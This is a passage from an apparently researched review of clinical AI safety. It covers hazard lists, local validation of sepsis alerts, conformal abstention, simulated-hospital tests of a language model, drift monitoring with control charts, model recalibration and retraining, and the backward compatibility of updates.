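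One hazard they found was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, which can make blood pressure rise or fall dangerously. The team listed 19 possible causes. Five were in the model's design or training, and others included a kinked tube and a nurse's calculation error. In the records of 2,160 patients, clinicians had made a very large jump in dose for 3%, but the original model would have done so for 35%. The team then gave the model information about the previous dose and penalised large jumps, which reduced the model's rate to 8%.

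They concluded that the new model met their requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". But 8% is nearly three times 3%, and a numerical requirement would have shown whether that was good enough. The search was still worthwhile because a test of average benefit could easily have missed the sudden changes.

A safety case is only as complete as its list of hazards, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that an open environment is particularly difficult to describe completely. Use of the prostate software, for example, revealed that it could correctly classify a slide as cancerous but highlight too little of the tissue, a hazard its designers had not listed. AMLAS is also mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, not for language models, and it covers the learned component rather than the whole service around it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli,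 Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety argument for the whole system.

### Minimum accuracy at each site

A hospital can also require a minimum accuracy, for example that a sepsis alert catches at least 60% of cases and that at least 15% of its alerts are correct. The hospital needs to test the system on its own patients (local validation) to find out whether it meets that standard. When the Rajpurkar Lab at Harvard Medical School tested one AI system at 23 hospitals in 12 countries, the error was nearly three times as large at one hospital as at another.

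*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that no test permanently establishes a model's accuracy, because patients and the way clinicians measure things vary between places and over time. The paper cites a model that predicts death from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the plausible range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths in a new group could be from about a quarter of the predicted number to nearly twice the predicted number.

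Even a simple question can produce inconsistent data. In a study of ovarian tumours, 40 clinicians recorded whether patients were using hormonal therapy. The share of patients recorded as users ranged from roughly 0% to 20% across clinicians, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that every hospital should test a model before using it and retest it regularly. The hospital first tries the model on stored records, then runs it in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to staff. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between those cities.

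This argument is strongest for models whose inputs reflect local habits, such as the timing of test orders. Van Calster and colleagues accept that consistently good results at dozens of varied hospitals would be reassuring, though they would not guarantee good results at the next one. It seems reasonable to require a smaller local test for a model with such a record than for one that has worked at a single hospital.

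The main drawback of repeated validation is the number of patients it requires. A common rule is to include at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, which for a sepsis model means patients with sepsis.

| Patients tested | Share with sepsis | Encounters needed for 100 to 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 2,400 to 4,900 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 5,600 to 11,100 |
| Patients under 34 at the Boston-area hospitals | 0.7% | 14,300 to 28,600 |

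These numbers are still uncertain. If a model catches 60 of 100 septic patients, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 370 septic patients, or 9,000 encounters at Michigan's rate. A small hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and the same rate would need four and a half years to see that many, by which time its patients or the software would probably have changed. It could pool data with similar hospitals, but this might hide a problem that only one of them has.

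The minimum also has to use a suitable measure. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new patients. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank by risk. A hospital that required an AUROC of 0.70 might therefore reject a model mainly because of the hospital's own mix of patients. Limits on missed cases and false alerts are closer to what patients and staff experience.

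Testing also takes staff time, because someone has to extract the data and decide which patients really had sepsis. It need not take years at a large enough hospital. HealthLeaders reports that MetroHealth tested a sepsis model on its own patients in a couple of months. But many hospitals do no local testing. Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) describes a study that found local testing more common at hospitals that had high operating margins or had built their own models. The researchers suggest that other hospitals may lack the money or skills, or believe that nobody requires it. Nearly four in five hospitals in the study used models from their electronic records supplier (Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). A rule requiring every hospital to validate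 its models would therefore be hardest to meet for those with the least money and expertise, unless someone else pays or does the work.

### Refusing to answer

A specification can also require a system to give no answer when it is likely to be wrong, as COMPOSER does with unfamiliar data. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses data from past patients to set cut-offs with a known error rate, can be used to decide when to withhold an answer.

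Suppose a hospital is willing to let the system wrongly rule out sepsis in 10% of septic patients. It takes 99 past septic patients whose data played no part in training and ranks their risk scores. The tenth lowest score becomes the cut-off, and the system rules out sepsis only below it. If a new septic patient comes from the same population as those 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only ten of those places are below the cut-off, so the chance of wrongly ruling out sepsis is 10 in 100. In general, for n past patients and an allowed error rate α:

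cut-off = the k-th lowest score, where k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

chance of wrongly ruling out sepsis = k / (n + 1), which is at most α

The hospital sets a second cut-off the same way using patients without sepsis, so that the system rules out "no sepsis" only above the tenth highest of 99 scores. If the two cut-offs are 4% and 20%, a patient with a 2% risk gets no alert and one with a 30% risk gets an alert. For a patient at 12%, the system can't rule out either possibility, so it returns "uncertain" and leaves the decision to the clinician.

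The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model returns "uncertain" more often. But it applies only to the average over all septic patients. If one in seven of them is young, the system could miss 40% of the young ones and 5% of the rest and still miss 10% overall. The hospital also has to set the requirement separately for septic and non-septic patients, as in this example. If it only required the system to be right for 90% of all patients, a system that always answered "no sepsis" would pass at Michigan, where 96% of patients don't have it.

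These cut-offs catch ambiguous scores, but an unfamiliar patient can still get a score that looks clear. To catch these patients, the hospital can rank past patients by how unusual their data are and refuse to score anyone more unusual than 99% of them. This also excludes about 1% of ordinary patients, and it only catches differences that appear in the data, so a patient whose fluid losses nobody recorded would look normal.

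Dataset shift breaks the guarantee because new patients come from a different population than past ones. If septic patients at another hospital arrive earlier in their illness, their scores may be lower, and perhaps 25% of them will fall below the cut-off instead of 10%. The software can't detect this from the scores alone, so staff find out only if they check what happened to the patients. A change only in how common sepsis is does less harm, because the system still misses the same share of septic patients. The hospital can restore the guarantee by setting new cut-offs from its own recent patients, but that is another form of local validation.

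A system that refuses to score unfamiliar patients can also do harm if staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance. These patients may be among the sickest, so the specification has to include instructions for staff when the system gives no score.

### Simulated hospitals

Most of these specifications concern one patient at a time, but in a busy department a decision about one patient affects the others. If the system orders many tests for one patient, another may wait longer for a scan. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing language models in a simulated hospital. One part of the simulator tracks beds, staff and equipment, and another calculates how each patient's illness responds to treatment or delay. A hospital could then specify results for a whole shift, such as how long severely ill patients wait, without prescribing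 every step.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asclepius*, used the simulator to test Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, on 120 emergency patients. Each shift lasted six simulated hours, with 12 patients, four beds, six nurses and one doctor. The model had a written operating manual and entered orders through an interface like an electronic record. Another language model graded its work from 1 to 5. Claude averaged 4.39 for diagnosis but only 3.34 for timing and 2.94 for taking the critical actions. It correctly diagnosed one patient's dangerously fast heart rhythm but gave nothing to slow the heart. The patient's heart rate then rose from 135 to 153 and the oxygen level fell from 95% to 86%.

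The manual required the model to treat patients before discharging them or sending them to a ward. In the first two hours of a shift, 16% of the patients it discharged or sent to a ward had received at most one treatment order, compared with 57% in the last two hours. A language model given a clear rule therefore may not keep following it, and a test on single cases would not have shown this decline in compliance.

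Yuan and colleagues reduced the problem with three additions: a reference library of treatments, three helper agents, and another AI agent that rewrote the manual between shifts in response to recurring failures. With all three, the share rose only from 10% to 12% during a shift. On 48 patients new to the rewriting agent, the score for critical actions improved significantly, but the gains in timing and overall score could have been due to chance. There is little evidence that rewriting the manual caused the improvement, since it raised the overall score on these patients by only 0.02 points when the other two additions were already in place. It is still an attractive way to fill gaps that nobody foresaw.

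A language model also generated the patients' responses to treatment, and the researchers ran each test only once. The results may therefore reveal weaknesses to investigate, but a good score doesn't show that a system is safe for real patients. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) mentions alternatives that turn real hospital admissions into a series of decisions. The record of each admission shows what happened under only one course of treatment, whereas a simulator can respond to any decision, although its response may be wrong.

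### A specification for a sepsis alert

The paragraph below combines most of these parts into a specification for a predictive model. All its numbers are illustrative, and a hospital would have to choose its own.

The alert is for adults in the emergency department and general wards of one named hospital, except those who are pregnant, receiving end-of-life care or already being treated for sepsis. Every hour, the software uses age, vital signs and laboratory results from the past 24 hours to estimate the risk of sepsis, by the 2016 definition, within the next 12 hours. If the risk is above 8%, it alerts the patient's nurse, who examines the patient within 15 minutes and either calls a doctor or records a reason not to. If the patient has no complete blood count, or has data more unusual than those of 99% of past patients, the screen shows "No score: assess as usual" and never a low risk.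 The software never advises staff to stop or delay treatment, and answering an alert silences it for at most eight hours. The hospital first runs the software without showing staff the alerts, until it has scored 400 patients who develop sepsis. The hospital switches the alerts on only if the software flags at least 60% of these patients before a doctor orders antibiotics and at least 15% of all its alerts are correct. The software must also flag at least 50% of septic patients in each of three age groups (under 35, 35 to 69, and 70 or over). If a group has fewer than 100 cases, the hospital tells staff that the accuracy for that group is unknown. The hospital repeats the tests every year and after any change to the software, the laboratory equipment or the definition of sepsis. A named doctor switches the alerts off if the software fails a test, or if nurses receive more than two alerts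 each per shift for a week.

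## How is drift detected, and when does updating restore accuracy?

A hospital that tests its sepsis alert once a year, as in the specification above, could go almost a year without noticing a fault. Between tests, the hospital can monitor the system's input data, its output scores and alerts, and patients' later outcomes.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Outcomes are the only direct evidence of whether predictions were right, but they arrive late. A hospital has to wait two weeks to check a prediction of death within that time, or a year if the prediction is of a suicide attempt within a year. Staff may then need more time to code or review the records. The model's inputs and outputs are available immediately but give only indirect evidence.

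| Signal | Example of a warning | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The laboratory suddenly reports half as many tests | None | A change in what the same data mean |
| Outputs | The share of patients with alerts doubles | None | Errors that leave the overall spread of scores unchanged |
| Outcomes | Half as many patients die as the model predicted | Days to a year or more | Faults that are too recent or too rare to show up in the counts |

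A hospital that monitored only its models' inputs and outputs could have missed the effect of the 2016 redefinition of sepsis. Inputs can also change harmlessly, as when a hospital opens a clinic for young adults, for whom its models already work well.

Monitoring outcomes can also wrongly suggest that a model has drifted. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model in daily use at Vanderbilt, a university medical centre in Tennessee, that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number rose to about 136 because the medical centre had started using the model for a much broader group of patients. Among patients like the original ones, the number was still about 22. A team that saw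 only the overall figure might have retrained a model that had not got worse.

Chance also makes drift hard to detect, especially in small hospitals. If a model correctly predicts an average of ten deaths a month, the actual number will range from 4 to 17 in about 39 months out of 40. One bad month is therefore weak evidence of drift, and staff need a way to combine evidence over time.

### A control chart, step by step

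A control chart does this by keeping a running total and raising an alarm when the total passes a limit. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used one to check whether two commercial systems for reading chest X-rays had begun to report each finding more or less often than before. The chart for "more often" works like this:

1. From an initial set of X-rays, the software estimates how often the system reports the finding in patients of each age and sex. This gives every new patient an expected probability, p.
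2. The team decides what size of change to look for. Luis and colleagues chose a doubling of the odds, which turns a probability of p into 2p / (1 + p).
3. After each X-ray, the software adds a number to the total that shows how much better the result fits doubled odds than unchanged odds. If the system reports the finding, it adds ln(2 / (1 + p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If not, it subtracts ln(1 + p).
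4. In the standard version of the chart, a total below zero goes back to zero, so that a long quiet period can't cancel out later evidence.
5. The software raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. To set the limit, the researchers simulated 5,000 series of results from a system that had not changed, and chose a value that about 5% of the series would cross.

The first five patients on such a chart might look like this.

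| Expected probability | System reports the finding? | Added to the total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | −0.05 | 0 |
| 10% | Yes | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40% | No | −0.34 | 0.26 |
| 40% | Yes | +0.36 | 0.62 |
| 5% | Yes | +0.64 | 1.26 |

A positive result adds more to the total when the patient was unlikely to have one, so an influx of older patients with more findings should not set off the alarm by itself. If the finding normally appears in 10% of X-rays and its odds double, the total rises by an average of 0.03 per X-ray. With a limit of 6, chosen here for illustration, the alarm goes off after slightly fewer than 200 X-rays on average. A large hospital takes that many in a day or two, but detecting a change in a rarer finding would require more X-rays.

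The alarm means only that the system is reporting the finding more often. A pneumonia outbreak could trigger it as easily as a software fault, so someone has to look at the X-rays to find out which it was.

### Monitoring two X-ray systems in Britain

Luis and colleagues tested this method on stored X-rays, 898 from one NHS trust and 564 from another, to simulate monitoring in live use. The X-rays stayed inside each hospital's network, and the platform shared only summaries.

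The charts were steady for most findings but raised four alarms. One system reported a type of lung opacity more often and two changes in the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest. Neither vendor had updated its software. Each chart had a 5% risk of a false alarm, so some or all of the four could be due to chance. A product with 20 findings needs 40 charts, so about two would give a false alarm even if nothing had changed.

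The platform also flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust as unusual. About 90% of these had a real problem, most often a badly positioned patient. These flags are useful for improving image quality, but they aren't evidence of drift, because the way the researchers set the cut-off means that nearly 10% of images will exceed it even when nothing has changed.

A third part of the study tracked the people using the systems. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's results for 180 X-rays over ten sessions in three months. Agreement with the AI was steady at one trust. At the other, a statistical model estimated that it rose from about 70% to 83%. Those readers may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The study had no correct diagnoses to compare with, so it can't show which happened, and no single reader's change crossed the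 limits. Agreement is still worth monitoring, because over-reliance can make a system more dangerous even if the software and patients stay the same.

The study has no results on inputs or outputs from the second trust because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the researchers extracted that trust's data too late.

### Detecting drift without outcomes

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger monitoring system on the records of 143,049 patients from general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitored model predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. Each day, the monitoring software compares the model's outputs for patients from the latest 14 days with its outputs for earlier patients, and tests whether the difference is larger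 than chance would produce. This test does not require data on which patients died.

The software detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer (used to rule out blood clots). With this shift, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. The software found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, perhaps because this model relied little on troponin. It also found none when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but the 14-day comparisons showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Monitoring over too long a period can therefore miss a short but serious change.

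The researchers then simulated updating the model whenever the software detected a shift between March 2019 and August 2020. This worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best results came with 120 days between updates and training data from the previous 60 days. Training on longer periods made the model overfit and lose some of what it had learned before.

Subasri and colleagues report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a locked model. That figure is hard to believe because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in most groups of patients. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings on the same months of data they used to measure the benefit. Updating probably helped, but the study doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

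Changes in the input data alone can also signal that a model may lose accuracy. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. They trained a model for each of the 12 years to predict death in hospital and tested each one on every year. Separately, they grouped the years by how similar the patients' data were. Both analyses split the years into nearly the same two groups, before and after the hospital switched to the tenth edition of the international disease codes. Models did best on years from their own group. The match between the two analyses was statistically significant for almost every measure of accuracy.

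Someone looking only at the codes could therefore have expected the older models to do worse. But the study contains only 12 yearly points and one abrupt break, so it doesn't show that inputs can predict a slow decline. Anything else that changed around the same time would have produced the same match. The database also disguises admission dates, so they can be wrong by a year, but the main conclusions held when the researchers used three-year periods instead.

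Hospitals know about a change of codes long before it happens. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend assigning a team to follow planned changes in software, codes and guidelines and adapt the affected models in advance. Statistical monitoring can then detect changes that nobody announced. Davis and colleagues treat complaints from doctors and nurses as a last resort, because by then patients may have been harmed and staff may have stopped trusting the system.

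### Who does the monitoring?

In many hospitals, nobody checks for drift. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of these did not check continuously for drift. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that models in clinical use often have no plan for updates.

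For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists, lawyers and specialists in hospital data. Nearly all of them knew that models can get worse, and many had seen it happen, but usually someone had discovered the problem by chance. One described a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The head of medical informatics at a large academic centre said that the centre had not monitored anything five years earlier.

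Each group had reasons to think that checking a system in use was someone else's job. A machine learning researcher said it was not a researcher's role. Another expert said hospital IT departments were "too busy keeping the lights on". Doctors and nurses see individual errors, but a nurse who notices one strange score can't know that a colleague saw a similar one months earlier. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch every mistake to taking every player except the goalkeeper off a football field. Staff who learn to do the work well often leave for better-paid jobs.

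Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals also benefit from not looking for problems, because it is harder to hold them liable for harm they didn't know about. Some of the experts' comments fit this explanation, but lack of money and staff could produce the same neglect, and interviews can't show which matters more. The sample was small, and everyone in it did some academic research, so ordinary community hospitals may be in a worse position than the experts described.

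One expert proposed copying the rules for hospital laboratories. In the United States, each laboratory must check approved tests locally and appoint a director who is responsible for the results. A hospital could appoint someone to do the same for its models even where no law requires it. That person would also need the authority to switch a system off.

### The ladder of updates

After an alarm, the first step is to check whether the model is the problem. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, exported the same eye scan in three file formats. A model that traces the layers of the eye handled one correctly but made errors on the other two because the images differed slightly. In a case like this, staff can fix the problem by exporting the scans in the right format.

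If the model does need to change, the options range from altering one number to training it again and again.

| Update | What changes | Data needed | What it repairs | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the average risk | One number, added to every score | About 100 patients with the outcome, to get the average right to within about 20% | Risks that are all too high or all too low | Risks that are too extreme, or poor ranking |
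| Recalibrate | Two numbers | Somewhat more, from both high-risk and low-risk patients | Risks that are too extreme or too close together | Poor ranking |
| Refit | The weight of every input | Enough patients with the outcome to estimate every weight | Inputs whose link with the outcome has changed | Missing information |
| Retrain | The whole model, possibly with new inputs | Often thousands of patients, with any new inputs recorded | New tests, treatments or equipment | Patients whom the recorded data can't tell apart |
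| Learn continually | The model's parameters, repeatedly | A steady supply of cases with known answers | Differences that keep appearing between sites or over time | Wrong answers in the new data, which the model also learns |

The two smallest updates are short formulas. They use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

adjust the average risk: new log-odds = old log-odds + a

recalibrate: new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

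Adding a constant, a, to the log-odds multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as in the earlier correction for prevalence, but here the hospital calculates the factor from its own patients' outcomes. This is often needed, as it was for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its results on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Bringing the average down to 2.8% requires multiplying the odds by about 0.35, which would lower a predicted risk of 20% to about 8%.

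The second number, b, corrects the spread of the predictions. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. This helps when a model is overconfident. Neither update changes the AUROC, as long as b is positive.

Refitting can change how the model ranks patients, because it re-estimates every input's weight. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* includes an example, a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The researchers tried three updates on Chinese patients. These are the weights of two of the model's eight inputs.

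| | Original | Average adjusted | Recalibrated | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon opens the chest | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| Constant | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

All three updates gave adequate calibration, but refitting changed the model far more than the others. Opening the chest raised the odds of complications by about 60% in the original model and lowered them by 60% in the refitted one. This reversal may reflect a real difference in surgery among the Chinese patients, or it may be partly due to chance. The AUROC gain of 0.009 was well within its margin of error of about 0.06, so there is little evidence that the refitted model is better than the recalibrated one.

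### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

A larger update estimates more parameters from the same patients, so each estimate is less certain. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every method of regular updating was better than not updating, but that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well.

Small updates often work because calibration tends to fail before ranking does. Van Calster and colleagues cite several kidney injury models built on patients from 2003 and tested on later patients up to 2012. The models' AUROC stayed around 0.75, but all of them increasingly overestimated risk as kidney injury became rarer.

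The same happened much faster in the pandemic. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients. After every 500 new patients, the software tests the model on the latest 2,000 and updates it if predicted and observed risks differ by more than 3 percentage points on average. This reduced the average error by about 10 percentage points compared with leaving the model unchanged. Adjusting only the average risk worked almost as well as recalibrating, and all the methods had similar AUROCs.

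Recalibration is not always enough. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, states that recalibration is difficult when the inputs have different effects in the new patients. Suppose a new treatment halves the risk for patients with diabetes and does nothing for anyone else. Lowering every patient's estimate would correct the average, but the estimates would still be too high for diabetic patients and would now be too low for the others.

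A hospital therefore needs a way to decide how extensively to update its model. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a statistical test that recommends a type of update while guarding against overfitting and accounting for the uncertainty of small samples. Unlike some earlier tests, it also works for models other than regressions, such as random forests.

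Davis's group at Vanderbilt later combined the test with continuous monitoring. Their software compares predictions with outcomes as they arrive and warns when calibration gets worse. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) explains that the usual alternative, updating on a fixed schedule, is inefficient and sometimes makes predictions worse. The group tried this approach over six years on a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, the software retrained the model only once and recalibrated it twice. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overestimated risk.

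This approach depends on outcomes, so it reacts slowly when they take months to arrive. It may also react to a change that is statistically significant but too small to affect any patient's treatment. A hospital can avoid some unnecessary updates by deciding in advance how large an error must be to matter.

### Breathing tubes in 23 hospitals

For imaging systems, the usual choice is between retraining on local images and learning continually across hospitals. Chen and colleagues compared the two in a 2025 study in NEJM AI. That study also found, as noted earlier, that one system's error varied nearly threefold between hospitals. *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025), from Osaka Metropolitan University, one of the participants, describes the study's design.

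The study used chest X-rays, most from 2021, of 2,313 adults with breathing tubes in intensive care at 23 hospitals in 12 countries. Doctors check how far the tube's tip is from the point where the windpipe divides, because a tube that is too deep may supply only one lung and one that is too shallow can slip out. The AI system estimates this distance, and the researchers compared its estimates with radiologists' measurements.

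| Version of the system | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 16.39 mm |
| Fine-tuned separately at each hospital | 12.49 mm |
| Continual learning across hospitals | 10.58 mm |

In fine-tuning, each hospital trained its own copy of the original model on its own images. In continual learning, the hospitals passed one model along and each trained it in turn, so no images left the hospital they came from. Each hospital contributed only about 50 training images.

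Two thirds of the total improvement came from local fine-tuning alone, which is encouraging for hospitals that can't join an international project. A radiologist can measure the distances on fifty X-rays in a few hours. Continual learning reduced the error by a further 15%, but the additional data may explain this gain, rather than the sequential training. By the end, the model passed between hospitals had trained on more than 1,000 images, while each local copy had only about 50 new ones. A model trained on all the images together might have done just as well, though the hospitals would have had to share their data.

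The study is also weaker evidence about drift than about differences between hospitals, because nearly all the images come from about the same time. It shows that a model can adapt to many hospitals, but not whether it stays accurate at one of them for years. The task suits this kind of learning particularly well, because a radiologist can measure the right answer on the X-ray immediately.

The result is an average error for one measurement on stored images. An average of 10.58 mm could mean that nearly every estimate is wrong by about a centimetre, or that most are almost perfect and a few are dangerously wrong. Doctors need to know how often the system classifies a badly placed tube as safe, which can't be worked out from the average. No doctor acted on the estimates, so the study can't show whether patients would have benefited.

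### Training for drift in advance

Developers can also try to build a model that needs fewer updates. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose ADAPT, a method that assumes the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present. It first fits a separate model to each past year and to the current one. Among weighted mixtures of these models, it keeps those that still predict reasonably well for current patients. It then chooses the model that does best in the worst case across the remaining mixtures.

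One study tested ADAPT on predicting suicide attempts within a year among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham in Boston, using data from 2005 to 2021. Ageing here means the share of a model's AUROC above 0.5 that it loses compared with a new model. ADAPT lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight. A model trained on all past years lost 5.1% and 12.1% over the same periods, and one trained only on the latest year lost more than 17% after eight years. If a new model has an AUROC of 0.80, a 7.7% loss lowers it to about 0.78 and a 17% loss to about 0.75.

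ADAPT also kept most of its accuracy at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, losing 2.6% after two years. A more cautious method, maximin, lost accuracy more slowly over eight years at both places, but mainly because it started out less accurate.

The researchers acknowledge that ADAPT can't prepare a model for something unprecedented, such as a new pandemic. They measured only how well the models ranked patients, so a hospital using it would still need to check predicted risks against outcomes and perhaps recalibrate the model from time to time.

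### When to leave a model alone

In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies tell users to expect locked models to become less accurate over time. That is a good reason to monitor the models, but not to update them automatically. The second model that Davis and colleagues followed at Vanderbilt, which predicts readmission within 30 days, showed no clear trend for two and a half years and only a possible one in the last of the four years they studied.

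Updating a model that hasn't drifted can make it worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports a simulation in which the rate of deaths or other events stayed constant. The updated models were less well calibrated than the unchanged model because they adjusted to random variation in recent patients. When the event rate rose or fell, the unchanged model became steadily less well calibrated and updating helped. A small hospital is more likely to mistake random variation for drift, so it may do better to wait for more data before updating.

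Whether to recalibrate a model also depends on its purpose. Vanderbilt uses its readmission model to judge its quality of care by comparing actual with predicted readmissions. Towards the end of the study, actual readmissions may have started to fall below the predictions. If care had improved, recalibrating the model would have hidden the improvement. For a model that guides the treatment of individual patients, the same gap would be a reason to recalibrate, because the patients' estimated risks would be too high.

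Hospitals sometimes can't update a commercial model themselves. Davis and colleagues note that licences may forbid local recalibration or retraining, and that vendors often don't explain how they trained a model in enough detail for anyone else to update it. The hospital can still monitor the model, warn staff about its errors or switch it off, but it has to wait for the vendor to fix it.

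## How can an update make a system less predictable or less safe?

A vendor's update can make a system more accurate on average but wrong about some patients the old version got right. A series of updates can also make a system worse even if each one passes its test.

### New errors behind a better average

Suppose a hospital runs two versions of a system on the same 1,000 patients. The old version gets 900 of them right and the new one gets 930 right. The new version may have corrected 70 of the old one's errors and made 40 new ones.

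| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

Backward compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 860 of 900, or 96%. It can't be calculated from the rise in accuracy alone, because a new version that is right about 930 patients could be wrong about anywhere from 0 to 70 of the patients the old version got right.

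New errors are most dangerous where users have learned to rely on the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary doctor whose software predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy and is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors for these patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors and may keep accepting the software's advice for elderly patients when it is wrong.

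The experiment testing this idea used paid online workers rather than clinicians. In each of 150 rounds of a game, players decided whether an object was defective. Accepting advice from an AI called Marvin earned them 4 cents if the advice was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also skip the advice and get the right answer for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn when it was wrong, for example on blue squares.

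Halfway through, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced new errors, they did worse than players who kept the old version, because they had to relearn when to trust the advice. The game probably exaggerates the effect on doctors, since players could not judge the objects themselves, whereas a doctor can often see that a recommendation is wrong.

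Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility in models that predict death in hospital. They trained one model on 200 patients and its replacement on 5,000. With logistic regression, the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the replacement was right about only 40% of the patients the first model had got right. With a neural network, compatibility was 76%. The 40% figure is too extreme to apply to a good clinical model, because a replacement with compatibility that low can be more accurate than the first model only if the first was right about fewer than 63% of patients.

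These figures depend on the threshold, which is awkward when doctors use a score to decide whom to see first. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, therefore look at pairs made up of one patient who has the outcome and one who doesn't:

rank-based compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly / pairs that the old version ranks correctly

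In their illustration, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old version ranks 26 pairs correctly and the new version ranks 28 correctly. Both versions rank 25 of the same pairs correctly, so compatibility is 25/26, or 96%.

Ötles and colleagues then trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients and updated them with data from 5,000 others. An ordinary update had a compatibility of 94.7%, meaning it reversed about one in 19 of the pairs that the old model had ranked correctly. Adding a penalty for such reversals during training raised compatibility to 96.6%. The AUROC was 0.009 lower, which could be due to chance, but the margin of error also includes a loss of 0.030. They did not test the models with clinicians, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice the difference.

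A hospital that rejected the update in the first example to avoid 40 new errors would keep 70 old ones. Whether the hospital should accept the update depends on what the errors are. If the new version misses 40 patients with sepsis that the old version caught, and removes 70 false alarms, the old version may be safer despite its lower accuracy.

### Forgetting earlier patients

Further training can make a neural network's predictions worse for patients who were represented in the earlier training data but not in the new data. The network uses the same parameters for every kind of patient, and further training adjusts them to reduce errors on the new data, even if this increases errors for the missing group. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

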